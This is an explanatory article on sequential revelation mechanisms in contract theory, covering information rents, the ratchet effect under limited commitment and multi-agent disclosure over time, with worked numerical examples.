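# Sequential revelation mechanisms: how a principal can get agents to disclose private types over time

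## What does a principal give up to learn an agent's type?

A sequential revelation mechanism is a series of contracts through which an employer's workers, or a buyer's suppliers, disclose private information at different dates. A worker usually knows better than a manager how hard a task will be, and a supplier knows its own costs better than its buyer does. Everyone who has not yet disclosed anything works on the same terms. Those who declare that their cost is low move to separate terms, which may depend on when they declare it. The name and the formal model come from *Turning the Ratchet* (2025) by Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, which studies how an employer can learn about many workers over time when it can make binding promises only about the current period.

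Sequential revelation is part of contract theory, the economics of designing incentives. Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, divides the field's problems by what one side cannot see. This can be an action, such as how hard somebody works, or a fact about the other side, such as its costs or tastes. Economists call the second kind hidden information, or screening when the uninformed side sorts people by letting them choose among several offers. Sequential revelation is a screening problem. Carroll also warns that contract theory uses "toy" models, gross oversimplifications that exist to develop concepts, so the numbers below are meant only as illustrations.

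### The parties and what they want

The principal offers the contracts, and the agent holds the private information and does the work. An agent's type is a permanent characteristic that only the agent observes. Here it is the agent's cost of production, either low (L) or high (H). A contract (q, x) is an offer to pay x for producing the quantity q. The agent can accept the offer or reject it and get its outside option, which the model sets at zero.

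An agent of type θ who accepts earns x − C_θ(q), the payment minus its cost. The principal earns v(q) − x, where v(q) is the value of the output. The payment cancels when the two are added, leaving the surplus, π_θ(q) = v(q) − C_θ(q). The quantity q*_θ maximises this surplus. The cost gap, ΔC(q) = C_H(q) − C_L(q), is how much more it costs the high type than the low type to produce q. It grows with q because the low type produces each unit at a lower cost.

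*The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001), a textbook treatment of the two-type model, states the assumptions behind this set-up. Both sides can observe the quantity and the payment, and a court will enforce the contract. The principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, knowing how common each type is but not the type of any particular agent. The agent already knows its own cost when the offer arrives.

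As a running example, suppose v(q) = 2√q and cost is θq, with θ_L = 2 and θ_H = 3. Quantity cannot exceed 1, and half the agents have low cost. Surplus is largest where the value of one more unit, 1/√q, equals its cost. This gives q*_L = 1/4 with a surplus of 1/2, and q*_H = 1/9 with a surplus of 1/3.

If the principal could see types, it would offer each low-cost agent the contract (1/4, 1/2) and each high-cost agent the contract (1/9, 1/3). Each payment just covers the agent's cost, so both types would be willing to accept, and the principal would keep the whole surplus, an average of 0.417 per agent.

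### Why the low-cost agent earns a rent

Now suppose the principal cannot observe types and offers the same two contracts, hoping that each agent picks the one meant for it. High-cost agents do, but low-cost agents also pick the high-cost contract. Their own contract, (1/4, 1/2), leaves them with no gain, while (1/9, 1/3) pays them 1/3 for work that costs them only 2/9, a gain of 1/9. The principal therefore earns 1/3 per agent, the same as if it had offered only the high-cost contract.

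A menu that sorts agents properly has to satisfy two kinds of requirement. Participation constraints say that each type must do at least as well as its outside option:

x_L − C_L(q_L) ≥ 0 and x_H − C_H(q_H) ≥ 0.

Incentive constraints say that each type must like its own contract at least as much as the other one:

x_L − C_L(q_L) ≥ x_H − C_L(q_H) and x_H − C_H(q_H) ≥ x_L − C_H(q_L).

A menu is separating if the two types take different contracts and pooling if they take the same one. Under pooling, the incentive constraints hold trivially, and only the high-cost type's participation constraint matters, because any payment that covers a high cost also covers a low one. Adding the two incentive constraints gives ΔC(q_L) ≥ ΔC(q_H), and therefore q_L ≥ q_H, so the principal cannot ask more of the high-cost agent than of the low-cost one, whatever its own preferences.

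If a principal can commit to how it will use agents' answers, it cannot improve on a two-entry menu by offering a longer list of options or using several rounds of messages. This follows from the revelation principle. The principal can reach any equilibrium outcome of such a procedure by asking each agent for its type and basing the contract on the answer, with terms that make telling the truth in every agent's interest. It therefore loses nothing by offering one contract per type.

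To prove the principle, suppose that in some elaborate procedure the low type sends one message and the high type another. The principal can instead ask each agent its type directly and attach to each answer the outcome that the corresponding message used to produce. An agent who lies then gets what it would have got by sending the other type's message, which it had already chosen not to do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the first version to Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the extensions to several researchers who worked independently, including Roger Myerson. The principle reduces a search over every conceivable procedure to a well-defined optimisation problem. It depends on commitment, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare stress. If the principal may go back on how it uses a report, the proof no longer works as it stands, and theorists have had to develop other versions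 for that case.

With two contracts on the menu, the principal has no reason to pay the high-cost agent more than its cost, so x_H = C_H(q_H). A low-cost agent who takes that contract keeps the difference between the high cost and its own, which is C_H(q_H) − C_L(q_H) = ΔC(q_H). For it to choose the low-cost contract instead, that contract must give it at least as much. This payoff above the outside option is the information rent. It depends only on q_H, what the principal asks of the high-cost agent, so changing the low-cost agent's own contract cannot eliminate it.

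In a single period, a high-cost agent has little incentive to pose as a low-cost one. It would have to produce the larger quantity at its higher cost, and in the solution below it would lose money by doing so.

### Why the high-cost agent produces too little

The principal's profit per agent can now be written with quantities as the only unknowns. Let α_0 stand for the share of low-cost agents. Then profit is

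α_0 [π_L(q_L) − ΔC(q_H)] + (1 − α_0) π_H(q_H).

The low type's quantity appears only in its own surplus, so the principal sets it at q*_L. Economists call this result "no distortion at the top". The high type's quantity appears twice. Raising it adds to the surplus from high-cost agents, and it also adds to the rent of every low-cost agent. At q*_H the surplus curve is flat, so a small cut in quantity costs almost nothing, while the rent falls at once by the full change in ΔC. It always pays to cut a little. The principal stops where the two effects balance:

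v′(q_H) = C_H′(q_H) + [α_0 / (1 − α_0)] ΔC′(q_H).

The principal acts as though the high-cost agent's unit cost were higher than it is. The extra term represents the rent that each additional unit gives to low-cost agents. In the running example that term equals 1, so the principal treats the high type's unit cost of 3 as 4. The condition 1/√q = 4 then gives q_H = 1/16, a little over half of the efficient quantity of 1/9.

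The high-cost agent produces 1/16 and receives 3/16, which just covers its cost. The low-cost agent produces 1/4 and receives 9/16, of which 1/2 covers its cost and 1/16 is rent. It would also earn 3/16 − 2/16 = 1/16 from the high-cost contract, so it has no reason to switch. Models of this kind assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, but a slightly larger payment would make the low-cost agent strictly prefer its own contract. A high-cost agent who took the low-cost contract would receive 9/16 for work that costs it 3/4, a loss of 3/16.

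| Arrangement | Low-cost agent (q, x) | High-cost agent (q, x) | Rent of low-cost agent | Profit per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal sees types | (1/4, 1/2) | (1/9, 1/3) | 0 | 0.417 |
| Best menu | (1/4, 9/16) | (1/16, 3/16) | 1/16 | 0.375 |
| Separating menu with efficient quantities | (1/4, 11/18) | (1/9, 1/3) | 1/9 | 0.361 |
| One contract for all | (1/9, 1/3) | (1/9, 1/3) | 1/9 | 0.333 |
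| Low-cost agents only | (1/4, 1/2) | none | 0 | 0.25 |

Even with the best menu, the principal earns about 0.042 less per agent than it would if it knew their types. Three quarters of that loss is rent paid to the low-cost agents. The remaining quarter is surplus that nobody receives, because the high-cost agents produce less than the efficient amount. Comparing the second and third rows shows the gain from this distortion. By cutting q_H from 1/9 to 1/16, the principal gives up about 0.010 of surplus per agent but saves about 0.024 in rent.

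Carroll traces the idea to the nineteenth-century engineer Jules Dupuit, who asked why railways ran third-class carriages without roofs when a roof cost so little. He concluded that the company wanted to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third. It hits the poor, he wrote, "not because it wants to hurt them, but to frighten the rich". The roofless carriage corresponds to the contract with q_H = 1/16, which is poor enough to deter the agents it isn't meant for. Dupuit thought companies made first class too luxurious for the same reason, but the one-period model doesn't support that second claim, because the principal only has to stop one type from imitating the other.

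How far the principal cuts q_H depends on the share of low-cost agents. If only a tenth of agents had low costs, few would collect the rent, and q_H would be about 0.103, close to the efficient 0.111. If nine tenths did, q_H would fall to about 0.007. It would never reach zero in this example, because the first small amount of output is worth far more than it costs to produce. With other value functions, the principal may prefer to drop the high-cost agents altogether, which Laffont and Martimort call shut-down.

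A principal with just one contract to offer can serve all agents and earn π_H(q*_H), or serve only the low-cost ones and earn α_0 π_L(q*_L), where α_0 is the share of low-cost agents. Ekmekci and colleagues assume throughout that the first payoff is larger, which means that α_0 must be below π_H(q*_H)/π_L(q*_L). In the example, this limit is two thirds and α_0 is one half. Under this assumption, a principal that has learned nothing about its agents and expects to learn nothing treats them all as high-cost, which earns it 0.333 in the example.

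### Adding time

Most working relationships last longer than one period, and one might expect repetition to help the principal. After the first period it has seen which contract each agent chose, and if types are permanent, that choice reveals the agent's cost in every later period. Suppose both sides weight next period's payoff by a discount factor δ and the principal has full commitment, meaning that it can sign a contract for the whole relationship at the outset and cannot change the terms later, whatever it learns.

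The best long contract then repeats the one-period menu. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985), Laffont and Tirole attribute this result to David Baron and David Besanko and to Kevin Roberts. Baron and Besanko's *Regulation Information in a continuing Relationship* (1984) studies a regulator who faces a firm with private costs and can commit to a policy for the whole regulatory horizon.

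Laffont and Tirole compare any two-period contract, however much its terms vary over time, with a one-period lottery over the same terms. The lottery applies the first-period terms with probability 1/(1 + δ) and the second-period terms with probability δ/(1 + δ). Whatever type an agent reports, its expected payoff from the lottery is its discounted payoff from the two-period contract divided by 1 + δ. An agent who reports truthfully under the contract will therefore also do so in the lottery. The principal's profit is divided by 1 + δ too, so the contract and the lottery are equivalent for everyone apart from this scaling.

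But the principal can improve on a lottery over quantities by offering the average quantity for the average payment. In the running example, costs are proportional to output, so both types are indifferent to the change, while the principal prefers a steady quantity to a varying one because v is concave. Some fixed one-period menu therefore does at least as well as the lottery, and the best fixed menu is the one already found. The same argument holds with more than two periods, which only add outcomes to the lottery.

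The result depends on the agent's type being permanent. Laffont and Tirole note that if the agent drew a new, unrelated cost each period, the best long contract would be inefficient only in the first period. When it signs, such an agent knows no more than the principal about its later costs, so it earns no rent on them. An agent with a permanent cost already knows its costs in every period when it signs, so its rent grows with the length of the relationship. Over two periods, the rent is (1 + δ)ΔC(q_H), or (1 + δ)/16 in the example.

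Laffont and Martimort point out that high-cost agents under this solution go on producing 1/16 instead of the efficient 1/9, even though both sides know from the second period on who has the high cost. Moving one of these agents to the efficient contract would bring the principal an extra 1/48 per period and leave the agent no worse off. The principal could also save 1/16 by cutting a low-cost agent's pay from 9/16 to 1/2, now that it knows the agent's cost. It does neither because it promised at the start not to. If low-cost agents could foresee the first change, they would find posing as high-cost more attractive. The second change would take away their reward for telling the truth, so without a binding promise against it they would have good reason to hide their cost.

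Full commitment therefore yields 0.375 per agent in every period. Weaker commitment cannot yield more, because a principal with full commitment could have made the same promises. Offering the single contract (1/9, 1/3) to every agent each period yields 0.333 and requires no promise about the future. A scheme that uses short contracts to draw out types can therefore gain at most 1/24 per agent per period over the single contract.

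## Why do agents stay silent when contracts last only one period?

Few principals can commit to one contract for a whole relationship. Laffont and Tirole point out that one administration cannot bind the next, that contracts are costly to write, and that nobody can fully describe a future task or technology in advance. A principal with limited commitment must honour the contract for the current period but can offer any terms it likes in later periods. An agent that reveals a low cost now can expect lower pay or a heavier task later. Agents therefore hide high ability, which economists call the ratchet effect.

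*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; journal version 1985) gives the example of an efficient typist who soon has too much to type. The paper is mainly about central planning, where managers underproduced because a good year would bring a more demanding scheme the next year. Laffont and Tirole repeat a story about garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

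### Why no payment can separate the types

A principal deals with one agent, whose cost is low or high, in a relationship with no fixed end. In the first period the principal offers (q, x) if the agent announces a low cost and (q_0, x_0) if it stays silent. If only a low-cost agent announces, the principal knows the agent's type from then on. In every later period it offers (q*_L, C_L(q*_L)) to a low-cost agent or (q*_H, C_H(q*_H)) to a high-cost agent, so neither earns more than its cost.

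A low-cost agent that stays silent has a better future than that. The principal takes it for a high-cost agent and pays it accordingly, so it earns ΔC(q*_H) in every later period. Seen from the first period, a payoff of 1 in each later period is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The low-cost agent therefore announces only if

x − C_L(q) ≥ x_0 − C_L(q_0) + [δ/(1 − δ)] ΔC(q*_H).

Since the principal will pay no rent later, the first payment has to make up for all of it at once.

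That payment may be large, and a high-cost agent can take it too. The agent would falsely announce a low cost, do the work once, and leave when the principal next offered a contract that covered only a low cost. Leaving costs it nothing, because an honest high-cost agent earns no rent by staying either. Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, call this strategy "take the money and run". To deter it, the contracts must satisfy

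x_0 − C_H(q_0) ≥ x − C_H(q).

Adding the two constraints cancels both payments and leaves

ΔC(q) ≥ ΔC(q_0) + [δ/(1 − δ)] ΔC(q*_H).

The principal can make this as easy as possible to satisfy by asking nothing of a silent agent in the first period. Setting q_0 = 0 and multiplying through by 1 − δ gives

(1 − δ) ΔC(q) ≥ δ ΔC(q*_H).

The payments have cancelled out, so changing them cannot help. Only the first task can separate the types, because it costs one type more than the other. The maximum quantity limits that cost difference, but the rent a low-cost agent gives up by announcing its type grows without limit as the discount factor δ approaches 1.

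In the running example, ΔC(q) = q and q*_H = 1/9, so the announcer must produce at least δ/[9(1 − δ)]. It cannot produce more than 1, so separation is impossible when δ exceeds 0.9. At δ = 0.9, all future periods together count as much as nine present ones, so a rent of 1/9 in each future period is worth 1 today.

| Discount factor δ | Future rent given up by announcing | Smallest q that can separate | Pay needed if q = 1 | High-cost agent's gain from taking that pay and quitting |
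|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.11 | −0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 2.44 | −0.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 2.11 | none | 4.11 | 1.11 |

(The table assumes that a silent agent produces nothing in the first period.)

Gerardi and Maestri prove the general version for costs proportional to output and a maximum quantity of 1. If the discount factor exceeds 1/(1 + q*_H), the principal cannot fully separate the types while employing both, either in the first period or after any later history.

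As δ rises, separating the types can stop being worthwhile before it becomes impossible. At δ = 0.8, the best separating menu sets a quantity of about 0.49 for the announcer, nearly twice the efficient quantity, and about 0.05 for the silent agent. The principal averages 0.355 per period, more than the 0.333 from offering everyone (1/9, 1/3). At δ = 0.9, the only separating menu sets a quantity of 1 for the announcer and 0 for the silent agent. The principal loses so much in the first period that its average falls to 0.325, and it would do better to learn nothing.

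If an agent that lied about its type had to stay, it would produce 1/4 for a payment of 1/2 in every later period, at a cost of 3/4. The prospect of losing 1/4 per period would keep high-cost agents honest at any discount factor. But agents can leave and avoid this loss. Laffont and Tirole note that this is why separation fails in their model when it succeeds in classic signalling models, where people take costly actions to prove their ability.

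A principal with full commitment avoids the clash by spreading the rent over every period. With limited commitment, it can stop paying rent in the second period. It has already learnt everything this agent can tell it, so it would gain nothing by keeping its promise. The agent will still accept. As Ekmekci and colleagues observe, a single agent can do little to punish a broken promise except quit, and an agent whose outside option is zero is no better off quitting.

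### Two periods

How much silence appears in a model depends on how long the relationship lasts. With two periods, a low-cost agent in the running example gives up at most δ/9 by announcing its type. Even if the principal asks for the efficient quantities from the start, separation requires 1/4 ≥ 1/9 + δ/9, which holds for every δ up to 1. Freixas and colleagues worked with two periods and two types, and accordingly found that agents sometimes disclose.

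In one model, the principal is a planner and the agent is a firm with high or low productivity. The planner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus per unit of output, and it resets both in the second period after seeing how much the firm produced in the first. An unproductive firm never earns rent in the second period, so in the first it produces whatever amount maximizes its profit in that period. A productive firm weighs present profit against future rent. It can pass for an unproductive firm by holding its output down, which costs it some profit now. The more certain the planner then is that the firm is unproductive, the less reason it has to keep the bonus low, and the more rent the productive firm earns in the second period.

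A productive firm reveals itself if hiding costs more than the largest rent it could bring, and always hides if hiding costs less than the rent available when the planner has learnt nothing. If the cost is between these two levels, the firm in equilibrium reveals itself with the probability that makes it indifferent between revealing itself and hiding. The more likely productive firms are to reveal themselves, the more strongly low output indicates low productivity, and the larger the rent from hiding.

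The planner can influence this choice through the first-period bonus. A higher bonus usually makes it more expensive for a firm to hold output down. When it does, Freixas and colleagues show that the best first-period bonus is at least as high as the best bonus for a single period. The planner may therefore accept a bonus that would be too generous for a single period in order to learn about the firm. If the two kinds of firm are much alike and the future matters, separating them would take a very high bonus and the information would be worth little, so the planner lets them pool. In other cases, the planner does best to offer first-period terms that only a productive firm will accept, even though it would want both kinds to operate if there were only one period.

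Laffont and Tirole (1988) keep the two periods but allow a continuum of types. A regulator pays for a project whose cost depends on the firm's efficiency and effort. The regulator sees the cost but cannot see efficiency or effort separately. They prove that no first-period scheme can make every type of firm reveal itself, however little weight the parties put on the second period.

The proof applies the two temptations from the two-type case to firms with nearly equal efficiency. Suppose every type chose a different cost level. Let M be the rate at which a firm's first-period payoff changes as it moves from its own cost level towards that of a slightly less efficient firm. A firm must not gain by imitating a slightly more efficient neighbour, taking that neighbour's reward and then quitting, which requires M ≥ 0. It also must not gain by imitating a slightly less efficient neighbour. Doing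 so would bring it a second-period rent equal to the difference in efficiency, weighted by δ, so the first-period loss must be at least as large, which requires M ≤ −δ. M cannot satisfy both conditions when δ is positive, so the types cannot all choose different cost levels.

A regulator can still separate two types over a short horizon if they are far enough apart and the task is big enough. But when types form a continuum, every firm can imitate a close neighbour at almost no cost, so separation fails. Laffont and Tirole show that it also fails with a finite number of types, provided there are enough of them and costs must stay within a given range. If efficiency is almost, but not exactly, the same in both periods, the regulator can separate all types but earns less than under the best scheme in which all types pool.

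They also ask what the regulator should do when it is already fairly sure how efficient the firm is. In a single period, it would still separate all the types, under a standard assumption about their distribution. Over two periods, a scheme can do better than the best full-pooling scheme, in which all types choose the same cost, only if nearly all types still pool or if the scheme is very intricate, with types that are far apart choosing the same cost and the choice switching back and forth infinitely often along the range. They show that full pooling beats every simple alternative, but they could not show that it is the best policy. Under full pooling, a more efficient firm exerts less effort in the first period because it can reach the common cost target with less.

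### Renting the same good again and again

A buyer with a private valuation faces much the same problem as an agent with a private cost. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) studies a seller who rents a good to one buyer period after period. The buyer's valuation is permanent and either high (h) or low (l), and both values exceed the seller's cost.

A buyer who pays more than l reveals a high valuation, and will pay h from then on. A buyer who refuses passes for a low-valuation one and later rents at l, gaining h − l per period. If the relationship has no end, a high-valuation buyer therefore accepts a revealing price p only if

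h − p ≥ [δ/(1 − δ)] (h − l).

Once δ exceeds 1/2, any such price lies below l. A low-valuation buyer would then also accept it and refuse the higher price later, so accepting the offer would not reveal the buyer's type. This is the earlier inequality with 1/(1 + q*_H) equal to 1/2, because the efficient quantity for both types here is the maximum of one unit.

Hart and Tirole's result concerns a finite number of periods, and Klaus Schmidt extended it in 1993 to any discrete distribution of valuations. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) summarises the result as saying that in every equilibrium the seller charges the lowest possible price in all but a fixed number of final rounds. For valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller with full commitment would charge 1/2 every day and earn n/4 over n days, whereas without commitment total revenue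 stays below a fixed amount however large n becomes. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) describes an equilibrium from the later literature in which the seller gives the good away every day when the horizon is infinite, δ is at least 1/2 and valuations may be as low as zero. The paper also shows that this equilibrium breaks down if some buyers ignore the future.

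A seller who rents without commitment earns less if she can recognise the buyer from one period to the next. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Liang's teaching note on Hart and Tirole's model, compares profits when high-valuation buyers are common enough that a committed seller would serve only them. If buyers are anonymous, renting without commitment earns as much as full commitment, because a buyer who pays a high price today faces no penalty later. If the seller can recognise them, renting without commitment earns less than selling the good outright. A long-term contract recovers part of the loss, even if the parties can renegotiate it.

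In the rental model, silence does not reduce total surplus. Both types value the good above its cost, so renting it to everyone at a low price is efficient, and silence affects only how the parties divide the gains. When the efficient quantity depends on the agent's type, however, silence reduces surplus. In the running example, a low-cost agent that passes for a high-cost one produces 1/9 instead of 1/4, and surplus falls from 0.5 to 0.444 in each period.

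### Patient parties and no final period

Gerardi and Maestri study this wasteful case over an infinite horizon. Each period a firm offers a worker a menu of one-period contracts, and a worker who rejects them all leaves for good. The firm always has two safe policies. It can offer the efficient high-cost contract forever and keep both types, or offer only the efficient low-cost contract and lose a high-cost worker. As before, the two policies are equally profitable when the probability of low cost is at a threshold, which is two thirds in the running example.

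When the parties are impatient enough, the firm can do better than either safe policy. In the equilibrium that Gerardi and Maestri construct, a firm that initially assigns a low enough probability to low cost offers two contracts each period. The high-cost worker always takes the same one, while the low-cost worker chooses between them at random, and the firm learns the type within a limited number of periods. As δ approaches 1, this possibility disappears, and the outcome of every equilibrium approaches permanent pooling if the initial probability of low cost is below the threshold, or immediate dismissal of a high-cost worker if it is above.

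The inequality derived earlier rules out a contract that reveals the type for certain, but by itself it doesn't rule out gradual disclosure. Both types could take both contracts, with slightly different probabilities, so that the firm's belief rose slowly from one half. Each step would then reveal little, and perhaps none would need a large payment.

To exclude this, Gerardi and Maestri first work out what happens when the belief is above the example's threshold of two thirds. They start with beliefs so high that even a firm with full commitment would employ only low-cost workers, then extend the result to lower beliefs in steps. At a belief just below the range already covered, keeping a high-cost worker for long would tempt a low-cost worker to imitate it. The firm could remove that temptation only by waiting longer to extract the full surplus from the low-cost worker. Because high-cost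 workers are relatively rare at such beliefs, the firm would lose more from this delay than it would gain from employing them. So at any belief above two thirds, a patient firm soon loses the high-cost worker and the low-cost worker soon stops earning a rent.

The next step is to show that the belief cannot jump across the threshold. Suppose that at a belief of one half the firm offered a contract whose acceptance would raise its belief to, say, 0.8. A low-cost worker who accepted would expect almost no future rent. By the same conflict between constraints as before, the high-cost worker could not have a long career ahead either, whichever contract it chose. The firm would therefore earn about half of π_L(q*_L), or 0.25, which is less than the 0.333 it could earn from pooling. It would never make such an offer, so any path to a higher belief has to pass close to two thirds.

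Suppose the belief does reach two thirds on some paths. Dismissal then earns the firm 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as pooling, so the firm has gained nothing by learning this much. It can't recover losses from distorting quantities along the way, so it must ask for a quantity of about 1/9 in nearly every period. A low-cost worker thus earns a rent of about 1/9 per period until the belief reaches two thirds and almost nothing afterwards, so the worker wants to delay that point for as long as possible.

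But a belief of two thirds means that two out of every three workers who reach it have low costs. Since the types were equally common at the start, a low-cost worker following its equilibrium strategy must reach that belief twice as often as a high-cost one. If the chances of reaching it early in the relationship were 40 percent for the low-cost worker and 20 percent for the high-cost worker, the low-cost worker would average 0.6 × 1/9 = 0.067 per period, but could average 0.8 × 1/9 = 0.089 by copying the high-cost worker's choices. It would therefore copy them, and the supposed disclosure would not happen. The same comparison applies whatever the chances are, as long as they do not shrink to zero. The belief may still change while staying below two thirds, but the firm then does best to treat the worker as high-cost anyway.

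If half the agents in the running example have low costs, the result suggests permanent pooling, with a profit of 0.333. If four fifths have low costs, it suggests that the principal would dismiss the high-cost agents and earn 0.4 from the low-cost agents alone. With full commitment, the principal would keep the high-cost agents on at a quantity of 1/49 and earn 0.429. Limited commitment can thus lead the principal to dismiss high-cost agents, and Gerardi and Maestri find that it widens the range of beliefs at which this happens.

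The example only illustrates their theorem, which also assumes that the worker bears a fixed cost in each period of employment and that the first unit of output has a finite marginal value. The result depends more on the assumption that quitting is final. If the firm can rehire a worker who has rejected its offers, the worker can credibly refuse harsh terms, and a patient firm can earn close to its full-commitment profit in some equilibria.

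## What is offered in each period, and what must hold for everyone to go along?

A principal with only one agent loses nothing by breaking its promise, because the agent has already disclosed all it knew. Ekmekci and colleagues keep the one-period contracts and irreversible quitting of the one-agent model, but add many agents who can see how the principal treats the others. If the principal cheats agents who have announced a low cost, those who have not yet announced can stay silent and withhold information it still needs.

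The agents form a continuum with a total mass of 1, so a group's mass is its share of all agents, and no single agent is large enough to affect any total. The same agents work for the principal period after period, starting in period 0, with no final date. A continuum suits settings where information arrives gradually and nobody knows how much is still to come. Ekmekci and colleagues mention large retailers such as Walmart, which deals with thousands of suppliers who each know their own costs.

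Costs and output values are as before, and quantities range from 0 to a maximum q̄, which is 1 in the running example. The model also assumes that the cost gap ΔC(q) is concave, meaning that its rate of growth never increases as q rises. This holds when costs are proportional to output.

As before, the principal must honour the current period's contracts but can break any promise about later periods. If it breaks one, every agent will see. Nobody can force an agent to announce its type, and an agent that refuses the current contract leaves for good with a payoff of zero.

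### One period, step by step

At the start of period t, the principal offers agents who have been silent so far a choice of two contracts. They can take the pooling contract, (q^P_t, x^P_t), or announce a low cost and take the separating contract, (q^S_t(t), x^S_t(t)), which comes with a promised contract (q^S_τ(t), x^S_τ(t)) for every later period τ. The date in brackets is when the agent announced, so cohorts that announce at different times can have different terms in the same period.

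The principal also makes an offer to each earlier cohort. If it keeps its promise to the agents who announced in period s, it now offers them (q^S_t(s), x^S_t(s)).

Next, the agents choose contracts. An agent announces its type by taking the separating contract, without sending a separate message. Finally, both sides carry out the accepted contracts, and the next period begins.

| Agent's history | Options in period t | What follows |
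|---|---|---|
| Silent so far | Take the pooling contract | The same three options next period |
| Silent so far | Announce a low cost and take the separating contract | The agent belongs to cohort t from then on |
| Silent so far | Quit | Zero in every period |
| Announced in period s | Take the contract now on offer to cohort s | The same two options next period |
| Announced in period s | Quit | Zero in every period |

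An agent who has announced its cost cannot return to the pool, because the principal now knows that cost and has no reason to let the agent collect the rent that silent low-cost agents get from the pooling contract.

Silent agents see what the principal offers to earlier cohorts before they decide whether to announce. If the principal breaks a promise in period t, its punishment is therefore to lose the announcements it expected in that period and all later ones.

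### Two agents over three periods

In the running example with δ = 0.95, no one-period payment could separate the types. The pooling contract is (1/9, 1/3) in every period. Once an agent announces, it produces 1/4 per period and receives 3/4 in each of the first eleven periods, 0.616 in the twelfth and 1/2 in every period after that.

In each period, 2 percent of the low-cost agents who are still silent announce. Half of all agents have low costs, so the first cohort has mass 0.01, the second 0.0098 and the third 0.0096. This simple scheme is modelled on a construction in the proofs of Ekmekci and colleagues. The principal could do better with a more elaborate one.

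Ann and Ben both have low costs. Ann announces in period 0 and Ben in period 1.

| Period | Ann's contract | Ann's rent | Ben's contract | Ben's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1/4, 3/4), announces | 1/4 | (1/9, 1/3), stays silent | 1/9 |
| 1 | (1/4, 3/4) | 1/4 | (1/4, 3/4), announces | 1/4 |
| 2 | (1/4, 3/4) | 1/4 | (1/4, 3/4) | 1/4 |

Ann's pay falls to 0.616 in period 11 and to 1/2 from period 12. Ben's pay falls in the same way one period later. Ann's rents, discounted to period 0, total 2.22. Ben earns 1/9 in the pool and then a stream just like Ann's, worth 0.95 × 2.22 when discounted to period 0. His rents therefore also total 2.22, so neither has reason to prefer the other's timing.

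By period 2, Ann and Ben depend entirely on the principal's promise. If the principal offered them (1/4, 1/2) instead of (1/4, 3/4), accepting and quitting would both be worth nothing to them. The principal would save 1/4 on each of them in that period.

No agent announces a high cost in this mechanism. Ekmekci and colleagues point out that the principal's best contract for an agent known to have a high cost is also its best contract for an agent whose type it does not know. In the example, that contract is (1/9, 1/3). An announcement of high cost would also be hard to believe, because a low-cost agent would make the same claim to get those terms.

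As low-cost agents leave the pool, the principal learns that those who remain silent are more likely to have high costs. The share of silent agents with low costs falls from half at the start to about 27 percent after fifty periods.

### What agents must be willing to do

Ekmekci and colleagues express payoffs as per-period averages. They multiply a discounted total by 1 − δ, so that a payoff of 1 in every period is worth exactly 1. From period t onwards, an agent of type θ who never announces gets

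U^P_{θ,t} = (1 − δ) Σ_{τ≥t} δ^{τ−t} [x^P_τ − C_θ(q^P_τ)],

and a low-cost agent who announced in period s gets

U^S_{L,t}(s) = (1 − δ) Σ_{τ≥t} δ^{τ−t} [x^S_τ(s) − C_L(q^S_τ(s))].

In the example, a low-cost agent averages 1/9 if it never announces. Ann's average, counted from period 0, is also 1/9.

The participation constraints keep agents from quitting:

U^P_{H,t} ≥ 0 for all t, and U^S_{L,τ}(t) ≥ 0 for every cohort t and every period τ ≥ t.

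Both conditions must hold at every date because an agent can leave at any date. The principal cannot pay Ann a large sum early and then recover it by paying her less than her costs for years, since she would quit as soon as the losses began. Low-cost agents who stay silent need no separate participation constraint, since payments that cover high costs also cover theirs.

The incentive constraint for the high type guards against taking the money and running. Honest silence must pay at least as much as a false announcement followed by quitting at the best moment:

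U^P_{H,t} ≥ sup_{T≥t} (1 − δ) Σ_{τ=t}^{T} δ^{τ−t} [x^S_τ(t) − C_H(q^S_τ(t))] for all t.

Here T is the last period the false announcer works before it quits, and "sup" is the highest value the sum reaches or approaches as T varies. In the example, a high-cost agent who announces falsely spends 3/4 to produce 1/4 and receives 3/4, so it breaks even for eleven periods. It would lose 0.134 in the twelfth period and 1/4 in each period after that. Its best option is to quit before the losses start, which leaves it with zero, as in the pool.

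This is why the principal cannot pay Ann's whole rent of 2.22 in period 0. Her first payment would then be 2.72, and a high-cost agent could do the work at a cost of 0.75, collect that payment, and quit.

The constraint covers every possible quitting date because checking only the first period would miss some profitable lies. Suppose separating contracts pay 0.65 in the first period and 0.90 in the second, for a quantity of 1/4 each time. An agent that announces a false type loses 0.10 in the first period and gains 0.15 in the second. If it then quits, it is 0.04 ahead after discounting, however bad the later terms are. The constraint therefore rules out such contracts.

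Low-cost agents have a different temptation, which is to wait. In the one-agent case, the alternative to announcing in the first period was to keep silent for good. Now an agent can also stay in the pool for a while and announce later, perhaps on better terms. For every period t in which some agents announce, the incentive constraint for the low type requires

U^S_{L,t}(t) ≥ sup_{T>t} { (1 − δ) Σ_{τ=t}^{T−1} δ^{τ−t} [x^P_τ − C_L(q^P_τ)] + δ^{T−t} U^S_{L,T}(T) }.

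The sum is what the agent earns in the pool before period T, and the last term is what it earns from announcing in period T. If the agent never announces, T is infinite.

If the principal became impatient and offered an extra 0.5 to anyone who announced in period 5, this constraint would fail in periods 0 to 4. A low-cost agent in the example loses nothing by waiting, and the bonus would be worth 0.39 to it in period 0. Ann and Ben would wait until period 5, as would every other low-cost agent due to announce earlier.

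The constraint must hold with equality whenever some, but not all, of the remaining low-cost agents announce in period t. This is the case when 0 < r_t < α_0 − R_t, where α_0 − R_t is the mass of low-cost agents still silent at the start of the period. If announcing were strictly better than waiting, all of them would announce in that period.

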